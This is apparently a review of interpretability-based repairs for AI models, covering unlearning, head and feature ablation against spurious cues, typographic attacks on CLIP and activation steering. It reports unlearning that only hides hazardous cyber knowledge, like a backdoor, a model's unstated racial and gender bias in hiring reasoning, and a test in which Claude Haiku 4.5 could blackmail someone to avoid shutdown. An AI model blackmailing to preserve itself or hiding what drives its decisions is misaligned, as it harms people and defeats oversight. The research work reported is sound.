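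Shone and Dunlap then examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Some of these models did little better than guessing on the usual test, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. But when Shone and Dunlap looked at the probabilities the models assigned to the answers, and not just the letter they chose, most of the models still appeared to know the material. ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that 14 of 23 models ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

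The neuron evidence also suggests that most of the methods hide knowledge rather than remove it. Some of the models seem to compute the right answer and then suppress it in the last layers, much as Guo and colleagues would expect from edits to the extraction stage. In others, cybersecurity text seems to set off a change that disrupts the model's computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way, so a developer who chose by test score alone could easily pick one that leaves the knowledge in place.

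Ranking the right answer first among several options is much easier than using the knowledge in practice, so the result does not show how much practical skill these models retain. It also does not show that the other nine models have lost the knowledge, since this measure might fail to detect it. Suppressing knowledge without removing it may be good enough when users can reach a model only through a chat service whose operator can block further attempts. It is a much weaker safeguard when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model.

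## Can removing the parts that follow a misleading cue make a model more robust?

Developers use unlearning to remove a piece of knowledge from a model. When the problem is a spurious cue, they usually only want to stop the cue from determining answers to which it is irrelevant, and the model can still recognise it.

A standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with photographs of places. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds usually appear on water, so a model can do well on ordinary photographs by looking at the background. In the Waterbirds test set, half of the 5,794 images show a bird on the wrong background. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the usual measure is:

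worst-group accuracy = lowest accuracy in any of the four groups

A model that looked only at the background would score 95% on a collection in which 95% of the birds were in their usual place, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

### From a list of heads to a change in accuracy

CLIP is a model that matches images with text. To use it as a classifier, a developer compares an image's vector with the vectors of captions such as "An image of a waterbird" and picks the closest caption. A transformer without a causal mask reads patches of the image instead of words. An extra position, called the class token, collects information from the patches, and its final vector represents the image.

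That vector is a sum of contributions, like the final vector of a language model, and it lies in the same space as the caption vectors. Researchers can therefore compare a single head's contribution with text. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to find the heads that encode background and ablate them:

1. Find the layers that matter. In a version of CLIP called ViT-L, only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect on the image's vector. They contain 64 heads.
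2. Describe each head in words. From 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT, an algorithm picks the one that accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then subtracts that direction and picks the next description.
3. Choose the heads. One head's top descriptions included a park, a subway station and a lake. Another's included Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. The researchers marked heads like these as encoding location.
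4. Replace each marked head's direct contribution with its average over many images. Every image now receives the same contribution from these heads, so they can't push a picture of a lake towards "waterbird".
5. Compare the new image vectors with the captions as before.

The table shows the accuracy of ViT-L and a larger version, ViT-H, before and after the ablation.

| Group | ViT-L before | ViT-L after | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
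|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 62.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 87.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| All images | 73.1% | 84.2% | 77.0% | 84.1% |

Ablating the selected heads raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 72.9%, while accuracy on waterbirds pictured against water fell by only one percentage point. Ablating ten random heads raised worst-group accuracy to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so most of the gain depended on choosing the right heads.

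ViT-H gained about 7 points overall, but the ablation mainly made it classify more birds on water as landbirds. That helps in this test, where most birds are landbirds, but ViT-H still misclassified more than half of the waterbirds on land. If the two kinds of bird were equally common and 95% of each appeared on their usual background, then based on the table's figures, the ablation would raise ViT-L's accuracy by about half a point and lower ViT-H's by about two points.

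Step 3 also depends on judgement, because many heads have no clear role. The top descriptions for one head mention a police car, Laos and a desert sandstorm. When Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested the same method in *Debiasing CLIP*, it raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy by 17 points instead of 25. On the hard half of CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal, it lowered accuracy in all three models they tested, from 66.1% to 62.5% for ViT-L.

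### Disabling the heads that read text

CLIP also reads words that appear in pictures. Someone can mislead it by sticking a note with the word "banana" on a chair, which researchers call a typographic attack. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the attention heads responsible by adding text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs. It scored each head based on how much of its attention to the picture went to the text.

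Hufe and colleagues then tested the heads in order, from the highest score down. They added a head to the ablation list if removing it improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped before the drop in accuracy on ordinary images reached one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row did not help. The final list had between 8 and 29 heads, depending on the model, and never more than about 10% of the total. They set these heads' contributions to the class token to zero and changed nothing else.

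To check whether the heads cause the problem, the researchers forced them to attend more to the class token and less to the picture. This weakened the attacks, and doing the reverse strengthened them.

The repair also worked on images unlike those used to choose the heads. On 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes, ViT-L's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. In a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the same kind of repair raised it to 81.4%.

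As a side effect, the repaired models are bad at reading. On a word-recognition test with a short list of candidate words, ViT-L fell from about 66% to 35.5%. Hufe and colleagues recommend the models only where misleading text is a greater risk than losing the ability to read.

They also tried a simple alternative, which is to detect any text in the picture and blur it before CLIP sees the image.

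| | Original | Heads ablated | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, misleading text | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-L, ordinary images | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| ViT-G, misleading text | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-G, ordinary images | 83.2% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

Blurring was more accurate than ablation against misleading text in all five models tested. But blurring requires running a text detector on every image, whereas ablation adds nothing to the running time. If the detector's extra running time is acceptable, there is little reason to change the model.

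The ablation also protects only the class token. Many vision-language systems, such as LLaVA, use the image-patch vectors too, so the text can still reach the rest of the system. Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get round the defence, because attackers cannot optimise written words with gradients. But an attacker could try many fonts, sizes and positions, and the study's artificial attacks used only three fonts.

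### Letting a person judge the features

Both of these repairs began with a cue that the researchers already had in mind. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method designed to work without naming the cue in advance and without any data in which the cue doesn't match the right answer.

In one difficult test, a simple classifier was trained to distinguish professors from nurses using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could get every example right by detecting gender. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

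Marks and colleagues used SAEs to split the model's activations into features and estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answers. This gave them a circuit of 67 features. For each one, they looked at the text that activated it most and at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to a person's profession and ablated them. These included features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

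The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means gender no longer predicts the answer.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
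| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. The ablation made this harder, so retraining on the same biased data then helped, because profession was the main signal left to learn from. The retrained classifier came within 3 points of one trained on balanced data. Ablating features chosen by human judgement also gave better results on the worst group than ablating features chosen with the help of labels. People could not have chosen neurons in the same way, because Marks and colleagues found that almost none of the neurons involved had a recognisable meaning.

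A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that this test is too easy. It describes a classifier trained on the biased data after gendered words were deleted from the biographies. The classifier used token vectors from a different model, before any layer had processed them. Its accuracy on balanced data was 92.7%, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on balanced data. These figures come from a single training run, but they suggest that this problem can be solved without an SAE. However, deleting the words requires already knowing that gender is the cue, whereas a person who inspects the features could discover it.

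SHIFT has since become a way to grade SAEs. A benchmark adapted from it measures how much of the possible improvement the ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended concept − accuracy before)

For profession accuracy in the table, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *AbsTopK* (2025) applied the benchmark to the same biographies and to Amazon reviews. *Aligned Training* (2026) used it to compare ways of training SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and found that on Pythia its own method isolated the cue better than standard training. These tests measure how well an SAE separates a cue that researchers have already labelled, so they don't cover the harder part of the original proposal, in which a person has to notice the cue.

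### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Deleting words is less likely to work when a cue can take many forms. A résumé may suggest someone's race through a name, a college or a club. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in such signals and asked whether to interview each candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the groups.

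Earlier studies had found that an instruction to ignore race and gender was enough to remove the bias, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for short, simple prompts. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the bias returned despite the instruction. The difference between groups rose from 2 points to 11 for Mistral Small 24B, and was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

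Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning removed the bias in this setting, but the bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but never mentioned either in its reasoning for those decisions.

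The repair changes the model's activations. It uses three quantities, computed separately for race and gender at each layer:

- u, the direction from one group's average activation to the other's, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaling the result to length 1
- b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u
- v, the activation that the model computes for the current token

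The edit is then:

new v = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the two groups' average positions along the race direction are 5 and 3, so b is 4. Résumés at 4.8 and 3.1 both move to 4, but they can still differ in every other direction. Karvonen and Marks make this adjustment at every token and every layer.

Deleting the direction would set every résumé's value along it to 0, far from the normal values for either group. In early tests, deletion worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving every activation to the midpoint between the two groups is less disruptive.

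The researchers found the directions with short artificial prompts, then tested the edit on real résumés in the longer, realistic prompts. The difference in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership in an alumni group, either at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black schools, or at Georgetown or Emory. Removing candidates' names would not have prevented that bias. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved racial bias but carried over poorly to other prompt templates.

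As a side effect, the edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. When the models had shown no bias to begin with, the edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 points.

This is the strongest of the four cases, because the obvious fix had failed and the repair also worked in settings the researchers had not used to build it. But the study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most prompts had no detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks found the same bias in commercial models but could edit only the open ones. Equal interview rates also do not show that a model picks the best candidates.

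### What makes a cue removable

These repairs worked because someone could recognise the cue, the model represented it separately from the information the task required, and the task could be done without it. Whether a cue is dispensable depends on the application. A model that sorts product photographs can ignore printed words, but a model that interprets road signs has to read them. Similarly, race should play no part in hiring, while a patient's sex can matter to a diagnosis.

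It is harder to tell from a head's label whether a cue is separate. Yeo and colleagues looked for the heads that contributed most when CLIP misclassified birds on the wrong background, compared with those that contributed most when it classified such images correctly. The heads they found seemed to link the background with a kind of bird, although they had expected heads that encode background. Ablating these heads damaged CLIP's ability to recognise backgrounds much less than ablating the heads that encode background. A developer who picks heads by their descriptions may therefore remove the model's knowledge of places when the problem is how the model uses that knowledge. For gender and occupation, Yeo and colleagues found that the same heads encoded gender and linked it with occupation.

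A cue can also be spread over too many features for one ablation to remove. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined eight SAE features in an aircraft classifier. Blurring the parts of the image where these features were active changed the model's output far more than suppressing the features did. Suppressing one feature across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average. The features identified image regions the model relied on, but other features carried much of the same evidence.

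In other cases, a feature matches a concept but has no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared a good SAE with a deliberately worsened one, using 22 features whose true directions were known. In the good SAE, ablating the matching feature typically affected the target about 169 times as much as everything else. In the bad one, 17 of the 22 matches did nothing, because the matched feature was never active when the concept appeared alone. Closer matches tended to have more specific effects (correlation 0.66), but a developer would still need to ablate each feature to confirm its effect.

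### Cues nobody has named

SHIFT is the only one of the four repairs designed to find an unknown cue, but the cue in its test was fairly easy to find. The researchers had to inspect only 67 features in a very small model, and the cue was gender, which is easy to recognise. A larger model might have thousands of relevant features, some with no obvious meaning.

Asking a language model what the misleading cues might be can avoid this work. Yeo and colleagues tested RoboShot, an existing method that does this, and it barely reduced gender bias in CLIP. They suspect the language model's safeguards kept it from naming gender as a possible source of bias.

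Locate-Then-Correct finds attention heads from the pattern of errors, so nobody has to describe what each head does. But it needs labels showing which images have mismatched backgrounds, so someone must already have identified background as the problem. When these labels came from CLIP's own predictions, the method still worked well on ViT-L, with a worst-group accuracy of 75.5%. On the smaller ViT-B, it reached only 61.8%, compared with 73.3% when the researchers supplied the labels. The heads found on Waterbirds were also of little use elsewhere. On CounterAnimal, the method raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

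Marks and colleagues had a more serious case in mind. If people train a model by rewarding answers they approve of, but cannot always tell whether an answer is good, then "the overseer will approve" and "this is the right thing to do" may predict the reward equally well. People could not build a balanced dataset to separate the two, because they would have to label it themselves and cannot tell the difference. A method that inspects features could help in principle, but this problem is very different from a gender cue in short biographies.

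### Ablation compared with retraining

When developers have suitable data, training usually works better than ablation alone. The table shows results from Yeo and colleagues for ViT-L on Waterbirds. "Just train twice" (JTT) trains a classifier once, then trains another with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Contrastive adapters are small modules added to a model and trained to bring its representations of same-class images closer together.

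| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 44.5% | 72.3% |
| Ablate heads chosen by description | 61.8% | 78.5% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 74.6% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary classifier trained on CLIP's vectors | 62.5% | 86.3% |
| JTT | 81.6% | 90.9% |
| Contrastive adapters | 83.7% | 89.3% |
| JTT with Locate-Then-Correct | 89.6% | 92.6% |

Training an ordinary classifier on biased data, without correcting for the bias, raised ViT-B's average accuracy from 72.1% to 78.5% but lowered its worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 35.2%. On ViT-L, both training methods that correct for the bias beat every training-free repair. On ViT-B, however, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, slightly below the 73.3% that Locate-Then-Correct reached without training. Adding Locate-Then-Correct to JTT gave the best worst-group accuracy on all three versions of CLIP that Yeo and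 colleagues tested. An internal repair can therefore be useful alongside retraining, even where it works less well on its own.

As well as ablating the misleading heads, Locate-Then-Correct strengthens the heads that help to identify the bird, using GPT-4o's descriptions of how the classes differ. When Yeo and colleagues tested the two steps separately, strengthening helped more than ablation, so finding the parts that do the task properly may be more useful than finding the parts at fault.

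A more recent approach changes the training images instead. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes training an image classifier on copies of the same bird with randomly generated backgrounds, and teaching it to treat the copies as equivalent. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, and 89.6% without the second step. The classifier differs in design from CLIP and was trained for this task, so their results are only loosely comparable. Like most of the ablations, the method requires knowing that the background is the misleading cue.

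Orgad and colleagues count targeted repairs like this among the most actionable results of interpretability research, but say they are not yet fully practical. Such repairs make the most sense when retraining is too expensive, when nobody can collect examples that separate the cue from the right answer, or when an instruction in the prompt has already failed, as it did in hiring.

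## If a model holds the right answer internally, can steering bring it out?

Ablation takes something out of a model's computation. If a model answers wrongly although its activations seem to contain the right answer, a developer may want to put something in instead. The usual way is to steer the residual stream:

new activation = old activation + α × v

The vector v is the direction of the change and α is its strength. To find v, researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a question followed by a true answer and the same question followed by a false one. They run the model on all of them and compare the activations at one layer:

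v = average activation for the true answers − average activation for the false answers

Developers can also add vectors while a model is still in training, but that is a separate technique.

Steering fails if α is too small to change the answer or so large that the text becomes incoherent. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as "contains emojis", and collected 1.4 million responses. For the emoji concept, weak steering left the answer unchanged, moderate steering added a few emojis, and strong steering produced a row of emojis instead of an answer. The share of successful responses rose with α and then fell, and the best range differed widely between concepts. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and the method used to find v. The researchers could predict the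 outcome fairly well from the activations for the first few tokens, which reduces the computation needed to search for a good strength.

### Steering towards true answers

Much of the interest in steering as a repair goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each attention head, the researchers trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones using the head's output. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, and the paper reports a gap of about 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers. This comparison favours the probe, which only has to judge an answer someone else has written and would be right half the time by guessing.

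To close the gap, Li and colleagues picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each one towards its average for true answers:

new head output = old head output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the unit-length direction, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. The chosen value was α = 15, a shift of 15 standard deviations. Stronger steering made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which counts as truthful but is uninformative. The main score therefore multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

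| LLaMA-7B | True | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned on true answers | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Steered | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Worked examples and steering | 53.5% | 51.4% |

Steering helped, but putting worked examples in the prompt helped more, and AxBench, a later benchmark, also found prompting hard to beat. The gain from steering depended on the direction. In a separate comparison, a random direction raised the combined score from 30.5% to only 31.2%. The probe's direction was the best for detecting the truth, but it changed answers less effectively than the difference between the two averages, raising the score to 34.8% compared with 42.3%.

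The same vectors also raised accuracy on three other tests by 1.5 to 4.7 points, so they had captured something that was not specific to TruthfulQA.

### Four methods on medical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods can correct more serious errors. They gave two models 400 short medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that called for action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign.

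Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the hazards (45%). A probe trained on its activations did far better, with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen benign case. Random guessing would score 50%. Steerling-8B detected 51 hazards (35%). It passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, whose activations a user can overwrite.

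The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways:

1. In Steerling, they overwrote the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard.
2. In Qwen, they trained an SAE on layer 14 and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in correct detections, or to twice that level.
3. They used the logit lens, which multiplies the activations at an intermediate layer by the model's output matrix to see which words the model would favour if it stopped there. This pointed to layer 22, where they added the average difference between detected and missed hazards. They call this activation patching, although it follows the steering formula.
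4. They did almost the same at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate, and called the vector a truthfulness separator vector.

The table shows how many missed hazards each change corrected and how many correct detections it lost. The Steerling rows cover only the 132 hazards in cases that a physician wrote.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
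| Steerling: hazard concepts set to a high normal level | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen: hazard features in the SAE, either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: random features in the SAE | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Qwen: patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
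| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

The best result, from the separator vector at strength 10, would raise Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 56%. Basu and colleagues go further than the evidence in concluding both that language models contain near-perfect knowledge of the task and that steering may have fundamental limits.

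### How much of this result holds up?

The probe may have learned to tell physician-written cases from patient messages, which is easier than recognizing a medical hazard. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that simply flagged every physician-written case would catch 92% of the hazards and raise false alarms on 27% of the benign cases. The probe's AUROC was already 96% at the first layer the researchers tested, before the model had done much processing, so differences in vocabulary may explain much of its success. The probe also learned from labelled cases, which the model never saw.

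The size of the gap is doubtful for other reasons. The paper subtracts the 45% detection rate from the 98.2% AUROC and reports a gap of 53 points, but these are different measures. The probe's accuracy over all 400 cases was 96%, and the accuracy of Qwen's answers was 70%. Many of those answers were probably also scored too low, because the scoring program looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and could miss advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined version of the program raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. About half of the "missed" hazards were therefore scoring failures, and some of the "corrections" may only be changes of wording.

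The Steerling result is weak evidence about steering, because the model could hardly do the task. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases. The hazard concepts were already close to zero, at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet setting them to zero reversed more than half of the correct detections. If the model flagged cases at random with a 36% probability on every run, running it again would correct 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detections. Overwriting random concepts had a similar effect, correcting 31% of the misses and losing 62% of the detections.

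The SAE was also poor, using an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features for each activation instead of a few. It was trained on the same 400 cases, which provided fewer than four token positions per feature. The SAE edit may have been too weak to matter, since even editing random features changed none of the outputs, while a random vector changed the result in 14 hazard cases. Basu and colleagues suggest instead that later layers made up for the edit.

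The separator vector is the most promising of the four. At strength 5 it gained a net 10 cases while a random vector lost 6, so its effect is probably real. The researchers ran out of computing time to run a random control at strength 10. They don't describe separate test cases for the vector, and they count only hazards, so it is unclear how many false alarms it added.

Even so, these quick interventions left most of the recorded errors in place in two fairly small models, and a very accurate probe did not make the errors easy to correct. Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe without steering, by running it beside the model and sending the cases it flags to a person. Researchers would first have to show that this works on real messages, and only 12 of the real messages in the study contained a hazard.

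### Why a probe can read what the model does not use

A probe can use any direction in the activations that separates two groups, even one that later layers don't respond to and that therefore has no effect on the model's answer. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 1 for dangerous messages and 0 for harmless ones, but no later component reads it. A probe could use that coordinate to classify every message correctly, but adding to it would not change the model's answer.

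The developer could steer along a direction that does affect the answer, but the steering formula adds the same vector for every input. The invented scores below measure how strongly a model leans towards raising the alarm, and it raises the alarm when the score is positive. For simplicity, steering adds the same amount to each score.

| Message | No steering | Steering adds 1 | Steering adds 3.5 |
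|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 | −3.0 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Hazard 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Benign 1 | −2.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Benign 2 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +2.7 |

Weak steering catches one hazard but causes one false alarm. Strong steering catches both hazards, but only by flagging every message. In effect, the vector has lowered the threshold for an alarm without connecting the information about danger to the decision, even if a probe could separate these four messages perfectly. In a real model, later layers can respond differently to the same vector from one message to another, so steering is sometimes more selective than in this example.

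In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of the invented country Norlandia. The model made up answers to about 70% of these questions, although a probe could perfectly separate invented things from real ones from layer 5 onwards. Steering with the average difference in activations between the two groups made the model refuse less often and invent more.

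They then compared a direction that detects invented things with one that promotes refusal words. The angle between them was about 83 degrees, where 90 would mean they are unrelated. Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction gave a vector that raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

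Galeone and colleagues show that the angle does not predict whether steering will work. The directions were nearly unrelated even for a formatting habit that was easy to steer. A small Llama model with a similar angle refused to answer questions about invented things without any steering, and the intervention had little effect on the larger Gemma 2 9B.

Sometimes the model does use the information, but adding one direction is not enough to change the outcome. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of the activations over the last 12 tokens of an agent's reasoning predicted how settled its next action was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the activations at all 12 tokens with those from another run, in which the model preferred a different action,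 produced that other action in 20.8% of cases.

### A single feature that withheld the answer

Steering had a much larger effect in a preliminary study from Anthropic. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two options each. The model answered all of them correctly, but when a statement before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing.

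The researchers tested three explanations by looking at features and attention heads:

1. The framing might change which answer the model represents as correct. In about 93% of cases it did not, since a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option.
2. The usual heads might still select the right answer, with a later component reversing the choice. This was not so either, because those heads often attended more to the wrong option.
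3. Something might interfere with the heads' attention. A feature that normally appears when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative did so. Together with features that detect harm, it lowered the heads' attention to the right answer.

Suppressing this one "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only where it entered the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right answer did not reliably help, but strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%.

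Two differences help explain why this worked much better than the attempts on medical cases. Haiku had answered every question correctly without the harmful framing, so it had a working route from the information to the answer, and the researchers only had to remove an obstacle. They also chose the feature by tracing what disrupted that route, whereas Basu and colleagues chose features by how strongly those features were associated with hazards.

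But the 93% is not an improvement in the model, because withholding the answers was a safety behaviour. Suppressing the feature made the model give correct answers to people who had said they meant harm. Before its training as an assistant, the model scored 100% despite the harmful framing, but that did not make it better aligned. A developer might reasonably prefer an open refusal to a wrong answer, but that would require a different intervention. Suppressing the feature may also have side effects, since Goel and colleagues found signs of a similar mechanism when users describe medical symptoms and the model sends them to a doctor.

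### An average gain can hide many losses

Early studies of steering mostly reported its average effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 sets of questions about models' behaviour and personality. For each input, they measured how much the desired answer's score rose relative to the other answer's as they increased α. In several sets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

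An average can hide the scores that steering lowers. If steering raises two thirds of the scores by 1.5 and lowers the other third by 1.5, the average still rises by 0.5.

Part of the problem was a spurious cue that balancing the data didn't remove. The researchers made the desired answer "A" as often as "B", but some vectors still worked better when it was "A" and others when it was "B". The same happened with "Yes" and "No".

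Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions in the prompt. Steering vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. They tended to transfer less well when the new instructions changed how the unsteered model behaved. This is a drawback when steering is used as a repair, because developers often want it to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show.

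Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) found a similar failure rate on 36 of these sets with Llama-2-7B. About a third of all answers moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between sets. They also found that steering was more reliable when the difference in activations between contrasting examples pointed in a similar direction from pair to pair.

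### Predicting which vectors will work

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several such predictors on six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best one compares the distance between the two groups of examples with the spread inside each group:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of v)² / (variance with the behaviour + variance without it)

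If v has length 4 and each group has a variance of 10, the ratio is 16 / 20, or 0.8. If each variance is 40, it falls to 0.2. Across 38 sets of questions, the correlation between this ratio and the effect of steering was 0.76. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true direction of a behaviour, v was also close to that direction when the ratio was high.

This is compatible with the cases in which a perfect probe gave little control. A probe can rely on a difference that makes up a tiny part of the activations, but the ratio is high only if the groups are far apart compared with everything else that varies. In Gemma 2 2B, the rest of the activation was typically about 12 times as large as the part that marked something as invented.

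*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) instead uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix at an intermediate layer, to predict the effect of steering. The predictor is how often the right word already ranks first at that layer. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the predictor's highest value at any layer had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. A trained probe was a poor guide because it was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, even though steering in the early layers did nothing.

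The measure also shows which layer to steer. At layer 22 of the same model, steering changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, a middle layer that many researchers would have tried first, had no effect.

Billa's tests cover only single-token answers, and part of the correlation comes from concepts that scored zero on both measures. Still, the result fits the medical study, where words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" never ranked near the top of the logit lens output at any layer, even in the cases that Qwen got right.

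Anthropic researchers have tried to predict the effect of single features by looking at what each one connects to. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, give the example of two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote it. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature mainly feeds later features that write colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the model was asked for the code for green.

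The researchers also compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it. It was also the only one that led the model to blackmail when strengthened. An auditor could use such connections to decide which features to watch.

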